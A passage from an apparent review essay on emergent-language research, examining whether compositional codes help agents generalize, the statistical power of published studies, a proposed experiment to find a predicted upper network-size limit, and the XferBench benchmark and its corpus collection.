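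$$k\,(|P| + |N| + |\Sigma|) \;<\; |\theta| \;<\; k\,l\,|D|$$

Here $|\theta|$ is the number of weights, $|P|$, $|N|$ and $|\Sigma|$ are the numbers of rules, categories and symbols, $l$ is the message length in bits, and $|D|$ is the number of training objects. (The nine-object world from earlier is too small for this model. Resnick and colleagues call a language compositional only if it has more strings than its grammar has rules and categories, and there both counts are nine.)

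Below the lower limit, agents should fail even on the training objects. Above the upper limit, they should do perfectly on the training objects and badly on new ones. Messages also need at least $\log_2 N$ bits to distinguish $N$ objects, whatever the size of the network. Nobody can calculate $k$ for a real network, so the model predicts that both limits exist but not where they are.

### Evidence for one limit

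To test this, Resnick and colleagues used objects with six attributes, each with ten possible values. This gives a million possible objects and a grammar of 127 items (61 rules, 6 categories and 60 symbols). Telling a million objects apart takes at least 20 bits, and a compositional code takes 24, four for each attribute. They varied the message length from 19 to 25 bits and the network size from about 72,000 to 1.5 million weights, and trained each combination with ten seeds.

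The agents played a reconstruction game, and the test objects contained pairs of values that never occurred together in training. The measure of compositionality was residual entropy, the share of uncertainty about each attribute that remains after reading the bits that best encode it. It is 0 for a compositional code and 1 for one without this structure.

No agents solved the task with 20 bits or fewer. From 22 bits upward, networks with 365,800 weights or fewer sometimes failed, while larger ones almost always learned the whole language, including objects outside the training set. With 24 bits, even networks of around 72,400 weights could learn a perfectly compositional code in their best runs. These results are good evidence for a lower limit.

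Resnick and colleagues found no upper limit, either in this experiment or in a second one with four attributes. Memorizing was possible but rare. In one run with 24 bits and 971,400 weights, the agents scored 100% on the training objects and 0% on the validation objects, and their code was not compositional. Ten seeds are too few to detect such runs reliably. If one run in ten memorizes, there is about a one-in-three chance that none of ten runs will, because $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$.

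The networks were probably too small to test the upper limit in the formula. If the lower limit is 72,400 weights, $k$ is $72{,}400 / 127$, or about 570. The agents trained on batches of 1,000 objects, so the training set presumably had at least 1,000. The upper limit would then be at least $570 \times 24 \times 1{,}000$, or 13.7 million weights, about nine times the size of the largest network in the experiment. If the lower limit is 365,800, $k$ is about 2,880 and the upper limit is at least 69 million.

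On this reading, the missing upper limit does not count against the model, but the run that memorized with 971,400 weights should have been impossible. The two limits therefore can't share one value of $k$, although the formula assumes they do. If each limit has its own unknown constant, the upper limit could lie anywhere, and a researcher who failed to find it could always blame the size of the networks.

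### The revision that did not follow

Boldt and Mortensen cite this study as an example of good practice because it derives its predictions from explicit assumptions. By their account of theory-building, the model should be revised because half of the prediction failed. Resnick and colleagues called their failure to find the predicted limit the most important question for later work and suggested two explanations. Their networks may have been too small to memorize, or their training method may favor compositional codes.

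Bailey and colleagues discuss the hypothesis in their 2026 survey, but they still have evidence only for a minimum network size, and they cite no revised version. They suggest a possible reason why large networks generalize. Several studies have found compositional languages easier to learn than unsystematic ones, so a network with room to memorize may still learn the rules first. This would explain generalization by learning speed rather than limited storage, but they do not derive new size limits from it.

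Later experiments give a revised model two results to explain. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues, in *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages*, gave agents 10,000 objects from worlds of different sizes, nine tenths of them for training. When the 10,000 objects were all the combinations of two attributes with 100 values each, the agents rebuilt 92.7% of the new objects. When they were about half of the combinations of 140 values, the figure was 66.7%, and when they were a quarter of the combinations of 200 values, it was 22.8%. The number of training objects and the message length were the same each time, so the formula gives the same upper limit. It has no term for how many different partners each value meets in training, and that seems to matter a great deal. (The lower limit does rise with the number of values, but agents below it should fail on the training objects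 too.)

The other result looks more like the predicted upper limit. Auersperger and Pecina (2022), in *Defending Compositionality in Emergent Languages*, trained receivers alone on handwritten compositional messages and tested them on a value that had almost never appeared in training. Shrinking the receiver's hidden layer from 500 units to 100 raised accuracy from 44% to 81%, though results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of 32 and 21 points. In the full game with two agents, agents with smaller networks still did worse than agents with a different architecture. Still, the large receiver generalized worse than the small one, which is the effect Resnick and colleagues were looking for.

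### Four settings out of 141

To test whether compositional codes generalize better, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained agents on a reconstruction game in 141 settings, with ten seeds per setting. The objects had two to four attributes with 4 to 100 values each, and the messages had three to eight symbols from alphabets of 5 to 100. The researchers held out a tenth of the objects from training and kept only the runs that exceeded 99.9% accuracy on the rest. Within each setting, they calculated the rank correlation between accuracy on the held-out objects and each of three measures of compositionality: topsim, posdis and bosdis.

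At least one of the three correlations was significant, with $p$ below 0.01, in only 4 of the 141 settings. Topsim was significant in three settings, posdis in three and bosdis in one. Chance alone would produce about as many significant settings. A measure unrelated to generalization passes this threshold in one test in a hundred, so if the three measures are independent, at least one passes with probability $1 - 0.99^3 = 0.0297$, or in about 4.2 of the 141 settings. If the measures are correlated, they tend to pass together and the expected number falls, to 1.4 if the correlation is perfect. The measures are only weakly correlated in these languages, so the number expected by chance is probably closer to 4.2.

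A result that matches chance is convincing only if the experiment had enough statistical power to detect a real effect. With ten runs, a rank correlation has to reach nearly 0.8 to be significant at 0.01. The next table gives approximate figures for one measure, assuming that all ten runs in each setting succeeded and that the true correlation is the same everywhere.

| True correlation | Chance that ten runs give a significant result | Significant settings expected out of 141 | Runs needed for an 80% chance |
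|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 | – |
| 0.3 | 4% | 5 | 133 |
| 0.5 | 12% | 17 | 45 |
| 0.7 | 36% | 51 | 20 |

A single setting therefore reveals very little. Even if the true correlation were 0.5, seven or eight experiments in nine would miss it. A correlation of 0.5 in all 141 settings should have produced about 17 significant results for each measure, but there were at most three. A correlation of 0.3 would have produced about five, so a count of three does not rule it out. Averaging the 141 correlations, instead of counting the significant ones, could have revealed a consistent correlation as weak as about 0.1 from the same runs.

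A second problem is that in many settings accuracy on new objects hardly varied between runs, which left little for any property of the language to explain. Agents in small worlds, with few possible objects, hardly generalized at all, and their accuracy was 0 with two attributes of ten values each. In large worlds, many runs were nearly perfect. Across settings, the correlation between the number of possible objects and accuracy on new ones was 0.86.

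Smaller studies have even less power. *Semantics and Spatiality of Emergent Communication*, for example, has five runs per type of game, too few for a rank correlation to be significant at 0.01. Only 2 of the 120 possible orderings give a perfect correlation, one in each direction, so the smallest possible $p$ is 0.017.

None of this affects the claim that compositionality is necessary for generalization, because one counterexample is enough to refute it. In the largest world, some languages with over 98% accuracy on new objects scored as low as 0.02 on posdis, 0.03 on bosdis and 0.11 on topsim. Testing the claim that compositionality helps on average requires more runs.

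However, the counterexamples depend on the measures. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues analyzed a language with over 99% accuracy and a posdis of 0.70, which used three symbols to describe two attributes. The second symbol alone let the receiver guess the second attribute 68% of the time, and the third symbol alone let it guess the first attribute 89% of the time. The first symbol was almost useless alone but resolved the ambiguous cases, and combined with either of the others it gave the right answer every time. This language has considerable structure despite its imperfect score. Another successful language, with a posdis of 0.05, spread both attributes almost evenly over all three symbols, and the researchers could not interpret it.

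They also concluded that posdis is sufficient for generalization. Of the languages with a posdis above 0.5, 90% reached at least 80% accuracy on new objects, compared with 50% for bosdis and 11% for topsim. This evidence is weaker because it pools languages from worlds of every size, and world size strongly affects generalization. If high posdis were more common in large worlds, the same percentages could arise without any benefit from posdis.

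### When a compositional code pays off

Compositionality did, however, correlate with how well new agents learned the same languages. For each type of channel, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues trained 30 pairs of agents in the largest world and kept the pairs that generalized well. They froze each sender and trained three new receivers on its messages. With three-symbol messages and a vocabulary of 100 symbols, compositionality had a correlation of 0.85 to 0.87 with the new receivers' learning speed, depending on the measure, and about 0.80 with their accuracy on new objects. The correlations were weaker for a smaller receiver and for one with a different design, and they mostly vanished for the longest messages with a vocabulary of 50 symbols.

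So compositionality did predict generalization, but for listeners who had not grown up with the sender. An original receiver has had the whole of training to adapt to its partner's peculiarities. This experiment also had three times as many pairs per setting, which made moderate correlations easier to detect. (Three receivers learned from each sender, so their results are not fully independent.)

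The task matters as well as the listener. Kharitonov and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality*, replaced the sender with a program to control which language the receiver learned. The objects had two attributes with 31 values each. In the compositional language, the two symbols gave the two values, so an object with values 5 and 3 became "5, 3". In the other language, the symbols gave the difference and the sum, so the same object became "2, 8". Results outside the range wrapped around, as on a clock. A receiver needs both of these symbols to work out either value. Kharitonov and Baroni trained receivers on three tasks, with 20 seeds for each combination, and tested them on new objects.

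| What the receiver had to output | Accuracy, compositional messages | Accuracy, sum-and-difference messages |
|---|---|---|
| The two original values | 97% | 8% |
| Their difference and sum | 6% | 97% |
| Another arithmetic mixture of the two | 0% | 0% |

Learning speed followed the same pattern. The receivers needed about five passes through the training data when the language matched the task and about 20 when it matched the other task. In another experiment, receivers had to locate points on a plane, and rotating the coordinates in the messages by 45 degrees made little difference.

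Kharitonov and Baroni conclude that compositionality has no value apart from a task, and suggest that researchers could aim directly for fast learning and generalization. But their first row supports the usual belief. The task there is to rebuild the original values, as in the standard reconstruction game, and the compositional language did better by 89 points. The correlations among emergent languages may be weak partly because those languages differ far less from one another than the two compared here.

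Auersperger and Pecina defended compositionality by using a stricter definition of a new object. When researchers hold out a random tenth of the combinations, the agents still see every value paired with dozens of others during training. Auersperger and Pecina used two attributes with 100 values each and allowed the value 0 in only three training objects: (0, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0). The hard test set contained the other 196 objects with a 0. They ran 20 trials each with the standard agents and with agents that used a modified attention mechanism, which had worked well on similar problems, and compared the results.

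On ordinary new objects, the standard agents scored 91% and the modified ones 98%. On the hard test, the standard agents scored 0% and the modified ones 42% on average. The modified agents' scores clustered near 0%, 50% and 100%, depending on whether they could rebuild the rare value in neither position, one position or both. Their languages were also more compositional by posdis (0.71 against 0.32) and topsim (0.83 against 0.53), though not by bosdis (0.11 against 0.67). No run with low posdis and low topsim succeeded on the hard test, but many runs with high scores on these measures failed. Auersperger and Pecina conclude that compositionality is necessary but not sufficient for this kind of generalization.

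The evidence that compositional languages are necessary for generalization is not strong. The change in architecture may have caused both the compositional languages and the better generalization. The standard receiver managed only 44% on the rare value even with perfect messages, so its failures in the game are weak evidence about the language. Giving the modified receivers a noncompositional language and testing them on the rare value would help separate the two explanations.

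Timing may explain more of the disagreement. *Information Structure in Mappings* reports a strong correlation between a language's regularity and generalization early in training, which disappears once the language is regular enough to generalize reliably. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues measured languages only at the end of training, when such a correlation might already have disappeared. A researcher could test this by measuring both properties throughout training, which would also show which one rises first.

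Work from 2026 has not settled the question. *CtD* first trained agents to name single concepts, such as blue, and then had them describe images that combined concepts in ways not seen in training. On several datasets the agents reached perfect accuracy and perfect compositionality. The method is impressive, but because the training produces both together, it cannot show that one causes the other. Bailey and colleagues conclude that compositionality seems sufficient for generalization in some cases but is not always necessary. They also conclude that a compositional code can fail to generalize if it is built on features other than the ones the researcher tests.

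The belief is therefore most defensible in a limited form. Compositional codes help with new listeners, with tasks that use the attributes separately, and probably with objects that have rarely seen values. Agents that trained together can often handle new combinations of familiar values even if their code doesn't score well on the usual measures of compositionality.

### Deciding before the runs

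Both cases suggest what a researcher should write down before starting. A prediction needs a result that would refute it. Resnick and colleagues could not state one for the upper limit because they did not know $k$. The range of hyperparameters has to reach the region where the prediction applies. The number of seeds should depend on the smallest effect worth finding, since ten seeds are enough to detect only very large effects. The analysis also needs a rule for runs that fail. Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues dropped them, while Auersperger and Pecina kept them, and either choice can change a correlation. All four groups released their code, so anyone can rerun their experiments with more seeds.

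Marincat (2026), in *What You Can't See Is Still What You Learn*, mostly followed such a plan. The systems fall outside emergent communication in the strict sense, because each consists of four modules that share a small pretrained language model and pass one another lists of numbers. Each system had to carry out a chain of arithmetic steps. Marincat predicted that it would handle new chains better if each module could read only its own step.

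Marincat published the decision rules before choosing the seeds. Among other conditions, the restricted systems had to beat matched unrestricted ones by at least 20 percentage points in at least 11 of 12 pairs, with a median advantage of at least 25 points. The restricted systems beat them in all 12 pairs, with median advantages of 85 points on two-step chains and 86 on three-step chains. When Marincat cut off all messages as a control, the restricted systems' accuracy fell to chance.

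The rules also prevented some conclusions. An earlier study by Marincat counted as a failure because it scored 69.88% on a threshold of 70%. In the new study, another comparison was inconclusive because the results didn't meet the conditions for either verdict. Marincat also disclosed that the software evaluated each system as it finished, although the plan was that nobody would see results until all 60 were done. The 12 pairs came from only six sets of starting weights and one set of arithmetic problems, so they amount to fewer than 12 independent tests.

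### A plan to find the upper limit

The same approach could test the limit that Resnick and colleagues did not find. In their formula, the upper limit falls with the number of training objects, so a researcher can reduce the training set instead of building enormous networks. For example, three attributes with eight values each make 512 objects and a grammar of 52 items (25 rules, 3 categories and 24 symbols). Suppose the agents train on 200 of these objects with 12-bit messages. If $k$ carries over to the new agents, the earlier results put it between 570 and 2,880. The lower limit would then be between 30,000 and 150,000 weights, and the upper limit between 1.4 and 6.9 million.

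For any $k$ in that range, networks with 10,000 weights would be below both limits and should fail to learn, networks with 500,000 would be between the limits and should generalize, and networks with 10 million would be above both and should memorize. The comparison between the last two sizes is the important one.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Prediction | Agents with 500,000 weights rebuild more unseen objects than agents with 10 million, by 20 percentage points or more |
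| Refuting result | The 99% confidence interval for the difference lies entirely below 20 points |
| Seeds | 40 for each combination of network size and learning rate |
| Hyperparameters | Learning rates of 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003 for every size, with the main test at 0.001 |
| Analysis | Average accuracy on 100 unseen objects, counting every run, including failed ones |
| Controls | Shuffled messages, and receivers trained on handwritten compositional messages |
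| Release | Code, software versions, list of seeds and results of every run |

The researcher chooses the 20-point margin, since the model predicts only that large networks will tend to memorize. The number of seeds needed depends on the margin and on how much accuracy varies between runs. Suppose the standard deviation between runs is 25 points, close to the 27 points that Auersperger and Pecina saw on their hard test. With 40 seeds per size, the standard error of the difference is $25\sqrt{2/40} = 5.6$ points, and the 99% confidence interval extends 14.4 points on either side.

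An observed advantage above 14.4 points for the middle networks would be significant evidence of an upper limit. An advantage below 5.6 points would refute the prediction, and anything in between would be inconclusive. The experiment has an 84% chance of detecting a true advantage of 20 points, and the same chance of refuting the prediction if the true advantage is zero. With ten seeds per size, the chance of detecting a 20-point advantage would be only about 22%.

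A short pilot, using different seeds from the main experiment, should first confirm the standard deviation and show that the mid-sized networks generalize at all. Two hundred objects may be too few for that, and if no networks generalize, there will be no difference to find. The largest networks must also learn the training objects, say to 95% accuracy in at least 30 of the 40 runs. Otherwise, their results would show a failure to train rather than memorization.

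The controls test other explanations. If the receiver relies on the messages, shuffling them should reduce accuracy to about 1 in 512. If a large receiver does badly on new objects even with handwritten compositional messages, the problem is in the receiver rather than the code the agents invent. The other learning rates show whether the advantage persists when the large networks train slower or faster.

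The main experiment consists of 360 runs (three sizes, three learning rates and 40 seeds), not counting the receiver control. At ten minutes each, they would take 60 hours on one machine. If the medium-sized networks have no advantage, limited storage is the wrong explanation for these agents, and the next version of the model could instead assume that networks learn rules faster than lists. It would have to predict how much faster, and for which training sets they should learn lists first.

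## Comparing systems on a shared benchmark

The experiment planned above would test an explanation, but an engineer needs to know which of two systems produces the better language, and can only tell if both are tested under the same conditions. A benchmark fixes the task, data, training procedure and evaluation metric in advance, so that only the systems differ. Boldt and Mortensen give the example of two image classifiers, one trained on ImageNet and the other on a different collection, CIFAR-10. The classifiers' scores can't show which design is better, because the training data differ too.

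In 2022, Boldt and Mortensen expected a convincing benchmark to be hard to build until researchers agreed on which problems were worth solving, but they added that a good enough benchmark might itself produce some agreement. They built a benchmark two years later.

### What EGG contributes

Shared software came first, with the toolkit presented in *EGG* (Kharitonov, Chaabouni and colleagues, 2019). In one of its ready-made games, described in Facebook's announcement of EGG, one agent sees a handwritten digit and has to invent a code to tell the other which number it is. Before EGG, running such a game required expertise in both sequence models and reinforcement learning.

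Several groups besides its developers had used the EGG toolkit by 2022, and researchers who build a new game in it make that game available to everyone else. According to Boldt and Mortensen, a similar toolkit called ReferentialGym has seen less reuse. They also mention TexRel, a set of artificial images designed so that a compositional language could describe them well.

Shared code doesn't make results comparable by itself, because two groups that use EGG can still choose different objects, alphabets, distractors and measures.

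### Testing a language by what it teaches

In *Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2022) proposed a way to score languages from different games on one scale. Their method, corpus transfer, measures how well an emergent language prepares a language model (a network that predicts the next word or symbol in a text) to learn human languages.

Yao and colleagues first trained two agents to discriminate among 2.8 million photographs from the web. The sender then described the photographs in messages of up to 15 symbols, from a vocabulary of about 4,000. They trained a language model on these messages and then on a small amount of Wikipedia text, 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) in each of ten languages. Finally, they measured the model's perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options it chooses between when it predicts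 the next token.

Pretraining on 2 million tokens of emergent language reduced perplexity by 24.6% on average, more than pretraining on the same amount of Spanish Wikipedia. Increasing the corpus from 2 million to 30 million tokens reduced perplexity by a further 2.4% for the emergent language and 23.8% for Spanish.

Yao and colleagues also varied the preparation, using 15 million symbols each time, to find out where the benefit came from.

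| Preparation | Perplexity, Romanian | Perplexity, Hebrew |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent messages | 198 | 375 |
| The same messages with the symbols in each one shuffled | 211 | 383 |
| Messages from agents trained on random numbers, not photographs | 245 | 489 |
| None | 265 | 446 |
| Messages from an untrained sender | 313 | 575 |

An untrained sender's messages were worse than no preparation, so the benefit depends on the sender having learned to communicate.

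They also looked for a test that predicts these results with less computation. They saved 200 snapshots of senders during training and compared three measures with later performance on human languages. The best predictor was how easily a program could learn to translate the messages into captions of the same photographs, with a correlation of 0.76 for Romanian and 0.83 for Hebrew. The correlations were 0.67 and 0.74 for success at the game, and 0.03 and 0.003 for topographic similarity. The snapshots came from 20 training runs, so they are far from independent. The translation test also works only for games about captioned images.

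### XferBench, step by step

Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *XferBench*, turned corpus transfer into a benchmark that needs nothing but a file of messages, written as lists of numbers. It has five steps:

1. Start with a small language model, a version of GPT-2 with about 65 million weights, all set at random.
2. Train it on 15 million symbols of the emergent language, repeating the messages if there are too few.
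3. Reset its embeddings, the layers that link each symbol to the model's internal numbers.
4. For each of ten human languages, train a fresh copy of this model on 2 million tokens of Wikipedia and measure its error on text it has not seen.
5. Average the ten errors. A lower score is better.

The ten languages are Basque, Danish, Finnish, Hebrew, Indonesian, Japanese, Kazakh, Persian, Romanian and Urdu. The embeddings must be discarded because symbol 47 in an emergent language is unrelated to token 47 in Danish. The remaining layers carry over what they have learned about how the parts of a sequence depend on one another.

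The error is the cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model with no pretraining scores 5.43, a perplexity of $e^{5.43} \approx 228$. A model pretrained on French scores 5.22, a perplexity of about 185. The whole procedure takes about six hours on one graphics card.

Systems have to be tested with the same procedure, because the measured benefit of a corpus can change with the procedure. In experiments by Yao and colleagues, messages from their game reduced perplexity on Romanian by 25%, from 265 to 198. In XferBench, messages from the same game reduce it by about 7%, from 217 to 202. Both procedures use 15 million symbols of messages and 2 million tokens of Romanian, but they divide the text into tokens differently and train for different lengths of time.

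### Four hypotheses

Boldt and Mortensen stated four hypotheses about what a sound benchmark would show, then tested the benchmark under 17 pretraining conditions: seven human languages, two artificial languages of nested brackets, six emergent languages, random symbols, and no pretraining.

| Hypothesis | Result |
|---|---|
| Human languages do best, then emergent and artificial ones, then the random baselines | Supported |
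| Human languages score about the same | Partly supported: Chinese, Korean and Arabic did slightly but reliably better than French, Spanish, Russian and Hindi |
| Larger vocabularies, longer messages and larger corpora help | Partly supported: one game did better in its large version than in its small one, but the small version matched other languages with far larger vocabularies |
| Scores track performance on a practical task, English-to-French translation | Supported, with correlations of −0.75, −0.84 and −0.79 |

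The correlations are negative because a good language has a low error and a high translation score. Boldt and Mortensen ran the translation test in three ways. In the first, they used 50 million tokens of translation data and a high learning rate. In the second, they used the same data but froze every layer except the embeddings, so the model had to rely on what it had learned in pretraining. In the third, they used 10 million tokens and a lower learning rate. They scored the translations with chrF, which measures how many short character sequences a translation shares with a human one, on a scale up to 100.

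| Preparation | XferBench error | Translation, frozen layers | Translation, less data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5.18 | 22.2 | 35.2 |
| French | 5.22 | 31.4 | 35.8 |
| Hindi | 5.25 | 26.0 | 31.7 |
| Discrimination game, 100 symbols | 5.30 | 24.7 | 30.7 |
| Nested brackets with human word frequencies | 5.34 | 10.5 | 35.0 |
| Reconstruction game, 100 symbols | 5.36 | 18.4 | 25.4 |
| Photograph game by Yao and colleagues, 4,028 symbols | 5.36 | 20.1 | 25.6 |
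| Discrimination game, 6 symbols | 5.37 | 16.2 | 17.3 |
| Game about birds, 20 symbols | 5.37 | 21.6 | 24.6 |
| Game about shapes, 14 symbols | 5.38 | 18.4 | 23.3 |
| No pretraining | 5.43 | 4.3 | 28.1 |
| Random symbols | 5.50 | 3.0 | 19.7 |

The correlations with translation are less impressive than they look, because they cover everything from French to random noise, which almost any sensible measure would separate. A researcher comparing two emergent languages needs a score that separates emergent languages from each other, and this one barely does. The five emergent languages other than the best one all score between 5.36 and 5.38. Among those five, the correlation between error and translation with frozen layers is only about −0.2, though five rounded scores are weak evidence either way.

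The results in the last column also give reason for caution about practical use. With less translation data, pretraining on five of the six emergent languages gave worse results than no pretraining, while pretraining on the brackets did about as well as pretraining on a human language. With the most data and the high learning rate, two of the models pretrained on emergent languages gave the same output for every sentence. Boldt and Mortensen suspect that the learning rate was too high.

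### Seventy-three corpora

Comparing even a few systems took a lot of work because so much of the code was missing or hard to run. Boldt and Mortensen collected the systems' output in advance. Their Emergent Language Corpus Collection, or ELCC, holds 73 corpora, each from a single training run, along with the code that produced them. They give the number of source systems as both seven and eight, but their table lists seven. Four are signaling games, which supply 28 corpora, and two are navigation games, which supply 38. The other seven corpora come from Werewolf, a party game in which villagers try to work out who among them is a werewolf.

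The corpora vary widely in vocabulary size. One uses two different symbols, another uses 902, and the median is 10. The collection leaves out agents pretrained on human language, so it excludes studies like *From Signals to Structure*, in which both agents run on the commercial model gpt-5.4-mini. It also leaves out systems whose agents exchange only one symbol per game.

Boldt and Mortensen ran XferBench three times on every corpus. Most emergent languages did slightly better than no pretraining and much worse than human languages. The best by far came from the photograph game, played with a different set of images.

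The worst-scoring corpus came from agents that succeeded more than 90% of the time. In their game, a sender that sees the whole map guides a receiver that sees only its surroundings. The messages mostly repeat the same two symbols. Agents tend to send little more than a task requires, and these messages are probably enough to guide the receiver, but they give a language model almost nothing to learn.

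ELCC also made it possible to test design changes from earlier studies. In 2021 Jesse Mu and Noah Goodman introduced a game in which the sender sees several objects with something in common, such as being red, and the receiver has to recognize other red objects. They found that it led to more systematic languages than the ordinary game. In 2022 Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues replaced the usual pair of agents with groups of up to ten senders and ten receivers, and found no benefit from larger groups. Neither change made an appreciable difference to the XferBench score. This agrees with the earlier result for larger groups, but for Mu and Goodman's game it shows that a language can become more systematic without becoming better training data.

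Nobody can use ELCC to find out how the two qualities are related, because it stores messages without their meanings. Topographic similarity and most other measures of compositionality need both the messages and the meanings.

### A search through 1,171 settings

XferBench can also guide the design of a system. Most researchers choose hyperparameters by habit, but *Searching for the Most Human-like Emergent Language* reports an attempt to choose them using XferBench scores. Boldt and Mortensen varied ten settings in EGG's plain discrimination game, including vocabulary size, message length and learning rate. Testing every combination of three values per setting would take $3^{10}$, or about 59,000, trials, which is nearly seven years of computing if each trial takes an hour.

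The researchers used an automatic search instead. After each trial, the program divides the combinations of settings it has tried into a good group and a bad group by score. It then looks for a new combination that would be likely in the good group and unlikely in the bad one. To save time, they scored each trial on Danish alone, which accounts for 99% of the variation in the full score, and began with a shortened version of the test.

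| Stage | Trials | Pretraining symbols per test | Vocabulary sizes tried | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 578 | 1 million | 10 to 20,000 | Wide ranges for nearly every setting |
| 2 | 171 | 4 million | 300 to 30,000 | Ranges moved toward the better results |
| 3 | 140 | 15 million | 300 to 30,000 | Up to ten times more training for the agents |
| 4 | 282 | 15 million | 500 to 30,000 | Several settings fixed, others narrowed |

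The best trial had a vocabulary of 9,721 symbols and a message length of 16, and the next two had vocabularies of 12,496 and 8,096. The trained agents used only about 1,000 of their symbols. Vocabularies under 100 are common, and only one of the systems in ELCC produced a corpus with more than 70 different symbols. The best languages also needed larger networks, longer training and objects with more attributes than usual. Boldt and Mortensen recommend a vocabulary of 10,000 as a rule of thumb. These changes are easy to make if the goal is a language that resembles human text, but they would be wrong for an experiment that depends on a small alphabet to encourage compositionality.

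The researchers then took the three best languages, generated new messages from them, and ran the full benchmark three times. Repeating the test matters because the best of hundreds of noisy scores is usually due partly to luck. All three scored better than every earlier emergent language and one human language, Hindi.

The win over Hindi means little because XferBench encodes text in a way that uses far more tokens for Hindi. A passage that takes 470,000 tokens in Chinese and 900,000 in French takes 2.1 million in Hindi. Since the benchmark limits the number of tokens, a model pretrained on Hindi sees much less text. When Boldt and Mortensen used another encoding, the three languages needed similar numbers of tokens and scored about the same. The emergent languages were still well behind the other human languages.

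Two further details limit the result. The agents were meant to see each object as a row of zeros and ones, like the 1 0 0 1 that stood for the red square, but because of a coding mistake, which Boldt and Mortensen disclose, they saw plain numbers. An object with value 1 for one attribute and 2 for another appeared as "1, 2", which gives the values an order and a size that colors and shapes don't have. The agents still played well, so the languages and their scores are genuine, but a researcher who rebuilt the system as intended might find different best settings. The researchers also tuned their system on Danish, which is one of the ten languages in the final test. That probably made little difference to the ranking, since eight of the other nine languages would have favored nearly the same corpora.

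Boldt and Mortensen present the tuned game as a baseline. If a new game beats a carefully tuned old one, better tuning is no longer the likely explanation. But the baseline was already out of date when they published it, because they had found in a follow-up that agents with another kind of recurrent network, the LSTM, scored much better than those in the main search.

### Human likeness or variety

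The search also produced the clearest evidence about which languages do well on XferBench. In a separate set of 411 trials with randomly chosen settings, the correlation between a language's entropy and its error was −0.57, so more varied languages tended to do better. Entropy accounted for about a third of the variance in error. Task success correlated less strongly with error, at −0.40.

Entropy takes seconds to compute, so the researchers also ran 109 trials that aimed for high entropy alone. The resulting languages did about as well as the best corpus in ELCC, but significantly worse than the ones chosen using XferBench. High entropy seems to be necessary but not sufficient for a good score.

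A more extreme example is a corpus of random symbols, each equally likely. It has the highest entropy its vocabulary allows, yet it gave the worst result in the original tests, with an error of 5.50 compared with 5.43 for no pretraining. *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language* (2020) found the opposite, that models pretrained on unstructured data did better on English tasks than models trained from scratch, though it used a different kind of language model and different tasks. Boldt and Mortensen think XferBench scores depend partly on how pretraining primes a network to adapt, as well as on how similar the two languages are.

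So the benchmark rewards varied text with some predictable structure, but the structure may be quite simple. The shuffled messages in the experiments by Yao and colleagues are the best evidence. Emergent messages lowered perplexity on Romanian by 67 points, and the same messages in scrambled order still lowered it by 54, or about 80% of the benefit. For Hebrew the figure is 89%. Most of the gain came from which symbols appear, how often and in whose company, and little of it from anything like grammar. (A researcher could apply the same control to any XferBench result. The difference in score between a corpus and its shuffled copy would show how much word order contributes.)

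Nested brackets, another awkward case, are meaningless and not humanlike, but they beat five of the six emergent languages in the first XferBench tests. The best languages from the search also lack one of the best-known statistical features of human text. In human languages, a word's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank, which leaves a long tail of rare words. In these languages, the common symbols have similar frequencies and the rest drop quickly to almost zero. *Most human-like* in the title therefore means most useful for this kind of pretraining. Boldt and Mortensen acknowledge that their score is one meaningful notion of quality and not necessarily the best one.

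### When a compositional code looks random

Yao and colleagues, and Boldt and Mortensen, point out that a perfectly compositional language could do badly on such a test. The four-object world from the beginning shows why. Its compositional code is aa, ba, ab and bb. If the game draws the four objects equally often, each letter is equally likely to be a or b, whatever came before it. A language model could therefore learn no more from these messages than from random strings of a and b.

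Many researchers treat compositionality as a goal, while others want a language that resembles human text. In this world, progress toward one goal would work against the other. Yao and colleagues found near-zero correlations for topographic similarity, which suggests that in practice the two goals are unrelated rather than opposed. But those languages described photographs, and researchers have no agreed way to measure how similar photographs are in meaning.

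The conflict probably comes from how often each object appears, not from the code. People mention yellow bananas more often than blue ones. Suppose the game drew the blue square and the red circle 45% of the time each and the other two objects 5% each. The same code would then produce aa or bb in 90% of messages. After an a, the next letter would be another a 90% of the time, and its entropy would fall from 1 bit to 0.47. The code would be as compositional as before, and a model could learn to predict the second letter from the first.

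Boldt and Mortensen likewise suggest that the odd word frequencies in their best languages arise partly because objects are sampled uniformly. An experiment could test this without training any agents. A program would describe objects in a compositional code, once with all combinations of attributes equally common and once with realistic frequencies, and researchers would score both corpora with XferBench. If the second scored much better, researchers could pursue both goals by building less uniform worlds.

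### Who uses XferBench

So far, only Boldt and Mortensen appear to have published work using XferBench. A benchmark used by one group still helps that group, but it can't get rival groups to compete on the same terms, as ImageNet did.

Part of the reason may be that XferBench doesn't answer the questions most researchers ask. Toquebiau and colleagues, for example, studied conventions using single-symbol messages, which would give a language model no sequences to learn from. XferBench also takes hours to compute, compared with seconds for topographic similarity, and gives nearly the same score to most languages with small vocabularies. The two standard measures that Bailey and colleagues favor both depend on meanings, which XferBench ignores.

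Wider adoption would bring risks. The benchmark receives only a list of numbers, so it does not check that agents invented the language or that a listener could understand it. A competitor could raise the score by adding varied but useless symbols or by designing the language by hand. The rules would have to state which systems may enter and require a minimum success rate in the game.

The practical benefit is also uncertain. Boldt and Mortensen want emergent languages to serve as training data without the bias and copyright problems of text from the web. XferBench measures how much they help a model with 65 million weights that is given 2 million tokens of human text, roughly the length of twenty novels. Yao and colleagues found that the benefit shrinks as human data becomes plentiful. Pretraining an image-captioning model on emergent captions raised its score on a standard measure from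 30.8 to 35.7 with 5,000 training images, but only from 117.5 to 118.1 with the full set. The most plausible use is therefore for languages with very little written text.

### Math Takes Two

Another benchmark, published by Hugh Perkins in 2022, measures how strongly a network's design favors compositional codes. *Math Takes Two* (Cooper and Cooper, 2026) tests whether agents can invent a way to communicate numbers.

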